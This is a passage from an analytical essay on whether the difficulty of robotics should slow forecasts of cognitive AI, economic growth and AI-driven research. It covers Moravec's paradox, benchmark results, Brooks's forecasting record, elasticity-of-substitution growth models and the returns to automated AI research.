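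His main complaint about current robot training is that it ignores forces and inertia and so produces "just apps with legs and arms", but remote work requires only an app. If ignoring forces and inertia is what holds robots back, the problem is specific to machines that must push, lift and balance, and is no reason to expect AI to struggle with work such as accounting.

### The dispute over Moravec's paradox

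Hans Moravec, the roboticist after whom the paradox is named, wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution, which has been improving animals' senses and movements for something like a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We are so much better at seeing and walking than at reasoning that only reasoning feels hard. Goldfeder and colleagues apply the idea to chess, arguing that people are just bad at it and that playing far better than any human is not difficult by computational standards.

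If Moravec was right, clumsy robots are to be expected even when AI is brilliant at proving theorems, and they are no reason to lower forecasts of cognitive AI. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, accepts much of this explanation but draws a less reassuring conclusion from it.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil 2024) argues that the human genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take around 100 terabytes to record, while the genome holds only about 400 megabytes. Evolution could therefore design only the brain's layout and its way of learning, and it will have done this best for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but being good at it is of little use to an animal whose companions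 are bad at it, so there was less pressure to improve it. This corrects a problem with Moravec's account, which on its own would suggest that exchanging information should be hard for computers.

Erdil also proposed a rough way to tell which skills evolution has worked on. Strong selection leaves people much alike. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Wide differences between people with equal training therefore suggest that machines will master a skill early. In December 2024 he expected this to happen early for the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels and music, and parts of senior management, and later for the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

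Four months later, Erdil used the same reasoning to forecast AI's speed. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he observed that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research of the kind OpenAI's Deep Research does. AI's advantage in speed and cost shrinks as its tasks get closer to those evolution adapted us for. Much remote work involves such tasks, including keeping track of a long project, interpreting what is on a screen and deciding what to do next.

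He then estimated how much computing power it would take to do all of it. He put one human brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or about 10<sup>25</sup> for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, equivalent to four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total reaches 10<sup>26</sup> in about twenty years, ten times the figure for all human brains. This is one reason his median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in roughly twenty years. He gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten.

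The estimate is loose, as Erdil admits, because nobody knows whether AI will need more or less computation than a brain for the average job. It also covers *all* remote work, and AI could transform research long before it could do every office job, particularly since Erdil himself expects mathematics and programming to be automated early.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the whole discussion starts from a false premise. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he points out that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers have instead picked examples from the tasks that interest them. They ignore the endless number of tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses or measuring how bright an image is, and mostly ignore those that are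 hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Leaving out these two groups makes the remaining tasks fit the paradox.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs Moravec admired in the 1970s worked only in closed worlds with complete rules, such as stacking blocks. In open-ended fields like law, reasoning draws on common sense, which Moravec's paradox counts among the hard things. Tasks that count as hard don't necessarily stay hard for long, either. Computer vision was a standard example until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s. He concludes that the paradox has no predictive power, and that it gives people false comfort about robots and false alarm about superhuman reasoning.

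His point about selection is good, but it matters less to forecasters than to scientists. Forecasters care about paid work, which doesn't include noughts and crosses, so a sample of real jobs would avoid most of the problem. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) partly does this for the US labour market. It uses differences in human performance as a proxy for evolution's contribution, alongside measures such as how much data exists for each task. Such an index is not itself a test, but economists can later compare it with the work AI has actually taken over.

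"No predictive power" is also hard to reconcile with the order Erdil predicted. Mathematics and software did come first, with large gains, while plumbing has hardly moved. But other theories predict the same order. By December 2024 it was already clear that language models were better at code than at plumbing. Code is plentiful online and a computer can check whether it works, which would favour programming even if evolution had nothing to do with it. Narayanan suggests that AI may get stuck at legal reasoning because legal arguments can't be checked quickly and accurately. Separating the two explanations would require tasks for which they predict different results, such as a skill that is recent in evolutionary terms but leaves little data and is hard to check. Senior management is probably the best candidate on Erdil's list, and he expected a severe shortage of data there.

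### What Humanity's First Exam found

Some newer evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models. They wrote the questions in families of four close variants to find out whether a model that solved one would also solve the others.

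The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and across the variants. For every family, each of the five got the answers right at least once in four attempts, so the drop came from inconsistency. Among all 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

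This is good evidence that the roboticists' lesson about demonstrations holds for software, because the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time appeared even though no robot was involved. Small error rates also compound. If a job has twenty steps, each of which independently succeeds 97% of the time, and nobody catches the mistakes, the whole job succeeds only about 54% of the time. In practice an agent can often check its work and try again, which is easier after an error in a spreadsheet than after dropping a glass.

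Visual perception, however, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with images than with text and symbols. A forecaster who thinks robotics is a special case can therefore also cite the result. The models were weakest at visual perception, which is part of what makes robotics hard, and much stronger at the textual and symbolic work on which cognitive AI mostly depends.

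Kelly and colleagues' questions would make a poor test of Moravec's paradox, which they were not designed to test. The team kept a question only if it was easy for people and at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted "Shock Value", meaning that a failure should look absurd. They thus introduced Narayanan's selection effect on purpose. Still, the rules did not force the errors to be concentrated in vision, since puzzles about words, sums and logic could qualify too. Part of the 73% may reflect how many of the questions had pictures.

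*HumanSightBench* (2026), another November benchmark, found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer. Vision has therefore remained difficult, even if its breakthrough came in 2012, as Narayanan says. This matters for remote work, much of which involves looking at charts, scanned forms and cluttered screens. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported in its 2026 AI Index that models had passed the human level on several benchmarks by 2025 but were still below it at operating a computer. It also found that tests meant to stay hard for years did so for only months, so a weakness measured in one year may be gone by the next.

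### Brooks's record on software and on machines

If the lessons of robotics apply to all AI, someone who has learned them should predict progress in software about as well as progress in robotics. Brooks has written down enough predictions to allow a rough check.

In September 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a computer science student one month into a first programming class. Brooks offered this as a measure of how far AI was from doing AI research and rewriting its own code to get better and better. It was a statement about 2017 and carried no date, so nobody can mark it as a failed forecast. But he did infer from it that self-improving AI was a long way off, and that inference looks poor now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. (Whether this leads to the runaway improvement he was mocking is a separate matter.)

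His dated predictions from 2018 are more mixed. The verdicts in the table are his own, from the January 2026 scorecard.

| Prediction made in 2018 | Kind | What Brooks reported |
|---|---|---|
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning emerges between 2023 and 2027 | Software | Language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repeating itself: laboratory demonstration not before 2023, deployment in 2025 | Software | Too optimistic; the models talk well but lack lasting memory |
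| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major US city, not before 2032 | Machine | Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" eight years early, with remote human help |
| More restricted driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, not before 2028 | Machine | Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and had promised five more for 2026 |

The prediction in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Brooks admits that he "had no idea it would be LLMs", and in the same scorecard he describes language models as built from deep networks with many more layers, which makes them more a continuation of deep learning than something beyond it. He was right that a big advance would come and roughly when, but he could not have said what it would do. His prediction would not have helped a forecaster in 2018 judge whether AI would be writing software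 by 2026, and his remark about the one-page program would have discouraged them from expecting it.

His predictions about machines have been better, though not perfect. He was too pessimistic about driverless taxis in San Francisco, unless one counts their remote helpers against them, as he does, but he was far closer than the industry. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by January 2026, and none had come true. His doubts about robots that look after the elderly or carry parcels indoors have also held up.

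In each case he argued that because nobody had shown a machine doing the task, even badly, it must be far away. This reasoning gave him a good forecast for elder care but a bad one for code. The most likely reason is that learning is faster in software than in robotics. The web holds an enormous amount of code, and a program can be run in seconds without hurting anybody. Robot companies have to produce much of their data themselves, and a failed attempt may break something. If so, the lack of a demonstration is much stronger evidence that a capability is far away in robotics than in software.

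This is a small sample, and Brooks's remark about programming is only one case. He was too hopeful about conversational memory, so he is not consistently pessimistic about software. Still, his record gives a forecaster more reason to trust him about physical machines than about what AI models will be able to do.

### How fast generative AI has spread

A model can have an ability for years before most businesses use it, so adoption is a separate question from ability. Brooks says language models were generally accepted as the next big thing in 2023. His twenty-year estimate for software therefore runs to 2043, and nobody can yet say whether it is right, but some early figures exist.

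In April 2025 Erdil estimated that the AI industry's revenue was in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, while people worldwide earned about $20 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. AI was therefore earning roughly 0.1% of what it would earn by doing all that work at the same price. The share of work that AI was doing could have been a good deal higher, because revenue leaves out the value people get from free chatbots and AI may do a job for much less than the worker was paid.

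Growth is harder to interpret because the forecast depends on how it is extrapolated. NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips, had been adding about $20 billion in annual revenue every quarter since early 2023. If its revenue kept growing by the same percentage, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. If it kept adding the same number of dollars, getting there would take centuries. Erdil thinks both are unrealistic and expects growth to slow gradually. He points to the internet companies, whose combined revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. In the 25 years since, it has doubled at most twice after inflation. So a software industry can grow very quickly for a decade and still take far longer to spread through the economy, which roughly fits Brooks's distinction between the gold rush and the slower stages.

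Brooks's own evidence for the twenty years is thinner, because his estimate depends heavily on which events mark the start and end. He says every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux within about five years, but he reaches 21 years by taking his end date from Microsoft, which sold the main rival. For language models, one could start with the key research paper in 2017 or with the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. When a reader of the August essay suggested that such cycles were getting shorter and might now take ten years, Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that everyone in his historical examples had made it too. He may be right, but he gave no measurements of whether the cycles were getting shorter, which can be measured.

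Narayanan, who rejects Moravec's paradox, agrees with Brooks here. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* cites the forty years that electricity took to replace steam power in factories, and argues that breakthrough technologies may be especially slow to spread because the infrastructure to support them doesn't exist yet. Generative AI has a similar problem. Brooks treats software as quicker than hardware because copies are free once the machines exist, but a large language model needs expensive chips every time somebody uses it. In 2025, Erdil thought a shortage of chips was arguably limiting the use of AI more than a shortage of customers.

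Slow adoption should lower some cognitive forecasts but not others. If our forecaster's 30 points include a route in which ordinary offices everywhere hand their work to AI by 2035, Brooks's twenty years are a reason to lower that part of the forecast, and this reason doesn't depend on robotics. Slow adoption matters much less for a route that runs through AI research, because only a handful of companies need to adopt the technology, and they make the models and can use new ones before anyone else sees them.

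## The view that physical work caps economic growth

Many economists expect a limit on growth that would remain even if every business adopted AI immediately. An economy needs many kinds of work, and when one kind becomes abundant, the kinds that are still scarce limit how much the economy can produce. If AI could do all cognitive work but no physical work, growth would soon depend on physical work. Robotics would then be causally relevant to forecasts of explosive growth, including those that never mention robots, and premise 2 would fail for explosive growth.

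### Weak links

Economists call a step that holds back everything else a *weak link*. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. The quality of the shuttle's other parts could not make up for the failed seals.

A similar effect shows up in prices. Factories became much better at making televisions, while nursing and teaching changed little. Because televisions can't replace nurses or teachers, these services grew more expensive relative to televisions and took a larger share of people's income. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes this pattern, known as the Baumol effect, and cites research on US data that found uneven progress across industries had slowed overall productivity growth.

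Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, often uses the computer as his example. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises his recent essay, the computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Average US income has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and electrification, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate.

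The weak links can also be cognitive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are cognitive work, so a forecaster who expects AI to make them need not worry about this example, and a roboticist has no special expertise to add. The physical version of the argument is narrower. It concerns how much the remaining physical work would hold the economy back if AI could do all cognitive work.

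### What the same hands can produce

Economists often answer such questions with a formula called a production function:

Y = [aC<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)P<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup>

Y is output, C is the amount of cognitive work, P is the amount of physical work, and *a* is the weight of cognitive work in the economy. The number *r* determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually express it as the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1/(1 − r). When the elasticity is close to zero, extra work of one kind is useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. When it is very high, either kind can easily replace the other. Output has a ceiling, however much cognitive work there is, only if the elasticity is below 1.

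To illustrate, we can set *a* to 0.35, Epoch AI's rough figure for the share of US tasks that people can do remotely, although *a* should strictly be a share of income, not tasks. If C and P both start at 1, so does Y.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, which makes r equal to −1. The formula becomes Y = 1/(0.35/C + 0.65/P). As C grows without limit, 0.35/C approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.65, or 1.54. Unlimited free thinking would therefore raise output by only 54%, about as much as an economy growing 2% a year gains in 22 years.

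That assumes the people who used to do the cognitive work now do nothing. If they all became builders, nurses and drivers, and were as good as the people already in those jobs, P would rise to 1.54 as well and output would reach about 2.4 times its starting level.

At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to C<sup>0.35</sup> × P<sup>0.65</sup>, so a thousandfold rise in cognitive work multiplies output about 11 times with no extra physical work. The table holds P fixed and shows how quickly this multiple changes as the elasticity varies between these cases and beyond them.

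| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a thousandfold rise in cognitive work | Output with unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 3.1 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.9 | 6.5 times | 48 times |
| 1 | 11 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 137 times | No ceiling |
| 4 | 250 times | No ceiling |

The weight *a* matters much less than the elasticity. A pandemic-era study by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid about 46% of all wages. At an elasticity of 0.5, increasing *a* from 0.35 to 0.46 raises the ceiling from 1.54 to 1.85. Keeping *a* at 0.35 and increasing the elasticity to 0.9 raises the ceiling to 48.

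The figures in the table don't depend on when robots will be able to fold laundry. Two people who accept Brooks's forecast for robot hands, and so agree that P will stay about the same, can still disagree about whether output will rise by a fifth or grow 250-fold.

### What economists know about the elasticity

The best-known defence of the low end of the table is Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which uses an elasticity of 0.3. They suppose that cognitive labour accounts for a third of US GDP and that machines become infinitely productive at it, which raises GDP by 18%. (The formula strictly gives 19%, the figure Conversable Economist reports from Jones's essay.) With an elasticity of 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with 0.75 GDP more than triples. For software alone, which is about 2% of GDP, infinite productivity adds 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and less at 0.3.

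One of Jones and Tonetti's two main reasons for choosing an elasticity of 0.3 is a large body of research on how easily capital, such as machines and buildings, replaces labour. A review of that research argues for an average of 0.3, and two more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between individual tasks, because the studies partly measure firms handing further tasks to machines.

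Their other reason comes from the history of computers. If the elasticity is below 1, an input's share of income should shrink as it becomes abundant, because its price falls faster than its use grows. The share of US business income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

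Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* uses the same kind of formula but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o labelled 34% of the tasks that make up US occupations as remote, but all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations. The analysis covers elasticities from 0.5 to 10 and assumes that there are 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers as today and that half of the displaced people move into physical work. Output roughly doubles at the low end and grows more than tenfold at the high end, which its author thinks more likely. Over a decade, those increases would mean annual growth of about 7% and more than 25%, respectively.

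Three pieces of evidence lie behind that range:

- **Skilled and unskilled labour.** A review of 682 estimates found that most put the elasticity between the two at 1 to 3. Correcting for journals' preference for low results suggested a figure closer to 4.
- **The pandemic.** About a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gave an elasticity of 12.9, a figure that Epoch AI says to take "with a huge grain of salt".
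- **Food.** People cannot eat refrigerators, so food should be about as hard to replace as anything. Studies often set its elasticity with other goods at around 0.5, which the analysis uses as a pessimistic lower bound.

The pandemic is the weakest of the three. Most people who went home kept doing the same jobs on a laptop, and those jobs were the easiest to move. The lockdowns therefore showed that offices were less necessary than people had thought. Most nurses, farm workers and warehouse staff carried on in person, so the lockdowns did not show that more desk work could make up for less physical work. Government spending also supported output during this period.

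Comparing skilled with unskilled labour is better, but it only roughly matches the split between cognitive and physical work, because surgeons are highly skilled and work with their hands, while data-entry clerks need no degree and can work from home. The food figure is a guess about diets, and it is a weak lower bound because most of the estimates Jones and Tonetti cite are close to it or below it. Their own evidence concerns capital and labour, and capital includes excavators and assembly lines, so it doesn't separate cognitive from physical work either.

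All these estimates come from changes far smaller than a thousandfold. Suppose an economy has two industries, accountancy and bricklaying, and accountants can easily replace site visits with software but bricklayers cannot replace bricks. When cognitive work first gets cheaper, customers buy more accountancy and the economy appears very flexible. Once cognitive work is nearly free, almost all the remaining cost is bricklaying, so making cognitive work even cheaper achieves little. The elasticity for the whole economy can therefore start high and fall. Taken literally, an elasticity of 10 implies that the US economy would grow about 300-fold if remote work grew a thousandfold, and it is hard to see how enough physical work, such as building, cooking and cleaning, would get done to support that.

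Over time, however, physical work becomes easier to replace, since firms that cannot do without it this year may redesign their products over twenty years. The estimates are compatible with anything from a modest to a very large gain, but a figure below 1 seems the safer assumption for the first years after AI can do all remote work.

### From a ceiling to a growth rate

A ceiling on output doesn't limit how fast output can reach it. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would have to grow 4.4% a year to reach the 54% ceiling in ten years. If the displaced workers all moved to physical jobs in that time, growth would average 9% a year.

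This helps explain a surprising result from GATE, Epoch AI's computer model of AI and the economy. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, even though the model's default elasticity is about 0.6, a pessimistic value well below 1. In the simple formula, unlimited output from 30% of the economy at that elasticity would raise total output by 73%, which is three years of growth at 20%. Growth would then fade unless AI took over more tasks. In GATE, AI must automate 50% to 70% of tasks before growth passes 30% a year, Epoch AI's threshold for explosive growth.

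Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation that spreads over time. In their model, machines improve as researchers have new ideas, better machines take over more tasks, and this includes tasks in research, which produces further ideas. The speed depends on which part of history the future resembles:

| | AI continues the pattern of US business as a whole | All machines improve as fast as the computer industry did |
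|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | Becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

At an elasticity of 0.3, output in this model would rise only about 3.6 times if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people kept the other 5%. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. A sceptical roboticist would choose most of these too. Whether machines will ever be able to do the last 3% of tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years in the slow version of the model, but in the fast version it determines whether growth explodes by 2060 or collapses.

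The simulations depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of the economy machines had already taken over. The two economists asked its research tool to list tasks and judge when each was automated. It estimated that machines did a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this a "heroic measurement", and the results are sensitive to it. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks, but if ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

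They also use Moravec's paradox to justify assuming that firms automate the tasks on which human labour is most expensive. They say future research could test this, which seems wise given Narayanan's complaint that nobody has tested the paradox.

Those who expect faster growth often accept that weak links limit growth but think AI will remove them sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

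### Adding Moravec's paradox to a growth model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models a world in which all the bottlenecks can be removed. Replacing one unit of human work takes some amount of computation, which differs from task to task and is infinite if computers cannot do the task at all. He defines AGI as the point when this amount is finite for every task, and he assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing without limit.

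He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its value rises sharply if it doesn't. *Supplementary* work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, does not need to expand. As computing power grows, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. People may still have jobs, and on average they earn more than before AGI, but a worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computation that would replace her. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero.

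Restrepo deals with physical work in a few lines, by assuming that computers can control whatever machines the job needs. That assumption is reasonable for a model of the very long run, but his result cannot reassure anyone who rejects it, such as a roboticist who thinks that machines will never be able to care for the elderly.

Commenting on the model in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether so strong an assumption is necessary. They point out that growth could continue without limit even if AI could do only a subset of tasks, provided that the economy can keep growing by expanding those alone. For purely cognitive AI, the question is whether any such subset excludes physical work, which is much the same as asking whether the elasticity is at least 1. Thompson and colleagues add that scarce materials such as rare earths may limit growth even if AI can do every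 job.

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Marc Bara (2025) of ESADE Business School adds the difficulty of physical work back into the model. He splits work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes that the physical ones require far more computation, or in some cases are impossible to compute. In his numerical example, an hour of human physical work takes ten million times as much computation to replace as an hour of cognitive work. Computing power starts at 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year, while replacing all cognitive work takes 10<sup>23</sup> and replacing all physical work takes 10<sup>30</sup>.

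The waiting time is the natural logarithm of the required increase, divided by the growth rate. Bara assumes a continuous growth rate of 0.2 a year, which is about 22% annual growth. The tenfold increase for cognitive work then takes about 11.5 years, and the hundred-million-fold increase for physical work takes about 92 years. Labour's share of income stays near one half during the eight decades between them.

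The figure of 92 years depends heavily on that growth rate. According to Restrepo, the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, a rate of about 0.26 a year.

| Growth rate of computing power | Cognitive work automated after | Physical work automated after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year (Bara's assumption) | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| 0.26 a year (1980 to 2007) | 9 years | 72 years |
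| Doubling every year | 3.3 years | 27 years |

The growth rate could also be lower than Bara's. Thompson and colleagues note that microprocessors improved by 52% a year in the decade to 2003 but by 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, and that building more chips becomes expensive when chips stop getting better.

Other parts of the example are just as fragile. Bara cites 10<sup>22</sup> operations *per second* as the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, then uses the same number as the total *per year*. Converting the rate to a yearly total would make the starting stock about 30 million times larger and cut the 92 years to about six. On the other hand, he assumes only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a workforce a thousand times larger would delay both dates by 35 years. He presents the parameters as rough, and the 92 years is too sensitive to them to serve as a forecast.

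Computing power may also be the wrong thing to count. More chips do not directly give robots durable touch sensors or more training data.

Bara's example uses an elasticity of 1 with equal weights on the two kinds of work. These assumptions produce a labour share of one half, but they also let output keep growing at half the rate of computing power, or about 10% a year, with the number of physical workers fixed. If computing power doubled every year, output would grow by about 40% a year. So the version of the model that incorporates Moravec's paradox protects wages for physical work without capping economic growth. A cap requires assuming an elasticity below 1, and the difficulty of robotics is not evidence for that.

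### New methods, and what output leaves out

The ceiling in the formula depends on its most questionable assumption, that P stays fixed. When cognitive work is unlimited and the elasticity is below 1, output is proportional to P, so the ceiling doubles if better methods let the same workers do twice as much.

People have raised P many times without general-purpose robots. Farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. One combine harvester does the work of dozens of people, though it can only harvest crops. Purely cognitive AI could design more such specialized machines, plan building sites so that workers spend less time waiting, or find a drug that keeps patients out of hospital and so reduces the need for nursing. Economists estimated the published elasticities from the products and methods that existed at the time, so the estimates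 can't account for such changes.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new method makes people or machines more productive at a fixed list of tasks, and no new kinds of task appear. They considered letting inventors create new products with their own tasks, but left this for later because it complicated the model and gave many of the same predictions.

Economists have a good answer to the claim that new methods will lift the cap on growth, which is that many new methods appeared over the last 150 years and growth stayed at about 2%. But a limited number of human researchers produced those methods. If AI greatly speeds up invention, P could rise much faster than it has before, although that depends on how heavily research itself relies on laboratories and manual work.

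A different reply is that output is a poor measure of how much AI changes a society. GDP values things at their prices, and with a low elasticity, the price of whatever AI makes abundant falls sharply. Computers are everywhere but earn only 3% of business income, a share that understates how much they have changed life. Conversable Economist expects AI to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two, but thinks its effect on health may matter more than its effect on the economy, and that it might give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life. Such a change would arguably be transformative in Karnofsky's sense even if growth stayed at 2%.

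Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking a single link can disable a whole chain. His example is a person who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In slides for a talk in February, Jones included both his simulations of slow growth and a warning about catastrophic risk, and wrote that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of US GDP, on AI safety would be easy to justify. A forecaster who accepts his low elasticity has a reason to lower the probability she gave to explosive growth, but not the probability she gave to AI that gains power by breaking into computers.

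## Can research speed up without robots?

The economists' ceiling on output would rise if AI invented methods that let the same builders and nurses do far more. How quickly AI could invent them depends partly on how much physical work the research requires, which varies widely by field. People who improve AI models work almost entirely at a computer, while biologists have to grow cells, look after mice and wait to see whether patients recover.

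MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They point out that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most because these fields can advance through reasoning and simulation, while particle physics and drug development have to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

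### The software feedback loop

A *software intelligence explosion* would be rapidly accelerating AI progress in which AI improves AI software, without more chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how it could happen. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The loop has four steps:

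1. An AI company sets its models to work on AI research alongside its human staff.
2. Together they find better software, such as a training method that reaches the same ability with less computation.
3. The company puts the improved model to work almost immediately. The same chips can now run more copies of it, or abler ones.
4. The enlarged workforce finds the next improvement, and the cycle repeats.

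None of these steps requires handling physical objects. The first is well under way. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

AI could supply a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though they say this figure could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's models.

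Two opposing effects determine whether the loop speeds up. Each improvement enlarges the workforce, but researchers find the easy ideas first, so further improvements take more work. Economists summarise the balance in a number called the returns to research effort, or *r* (different from the exponent *r* in the growth formula). If *r* is 1.5 and research effort doubles every year, software quality eventually doubles one and a half times a year.

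Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the research effort. If r is above 1, the extra effort more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and there is no explosion.

Chan and colleagues derive this from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

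dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. The parameter λ determines how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. This growth rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

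The estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software progress currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the first nine take about 17 months in total, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today.

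The next table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% longer | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.6 years |
| 1.39 (the average used above) | 24% shorter | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 9 months |

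With an r of 1.1, software would have to become billions of times better before the pace of progress rose tenfold, and it would probably reach some physical limit first. So the estimate has to be well above 1 to imply an explosion, and the data do not establish that it is. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress fades.

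The estimates also come from years in which companies were buying many more chips, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the chips, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and including those would make it higher. The year and a half therefore comes from the middle of a wide range. It is counted from the day AI does *all* AI research and assumes that nothing else slows progress.

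### Chips for experiments

A shortage of chips is the most obvious thing that could prevent a speedup. Testing a new training method requires training models, and 20 million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has shown whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but results from small models may be a poor guide to what works in the largest ones.

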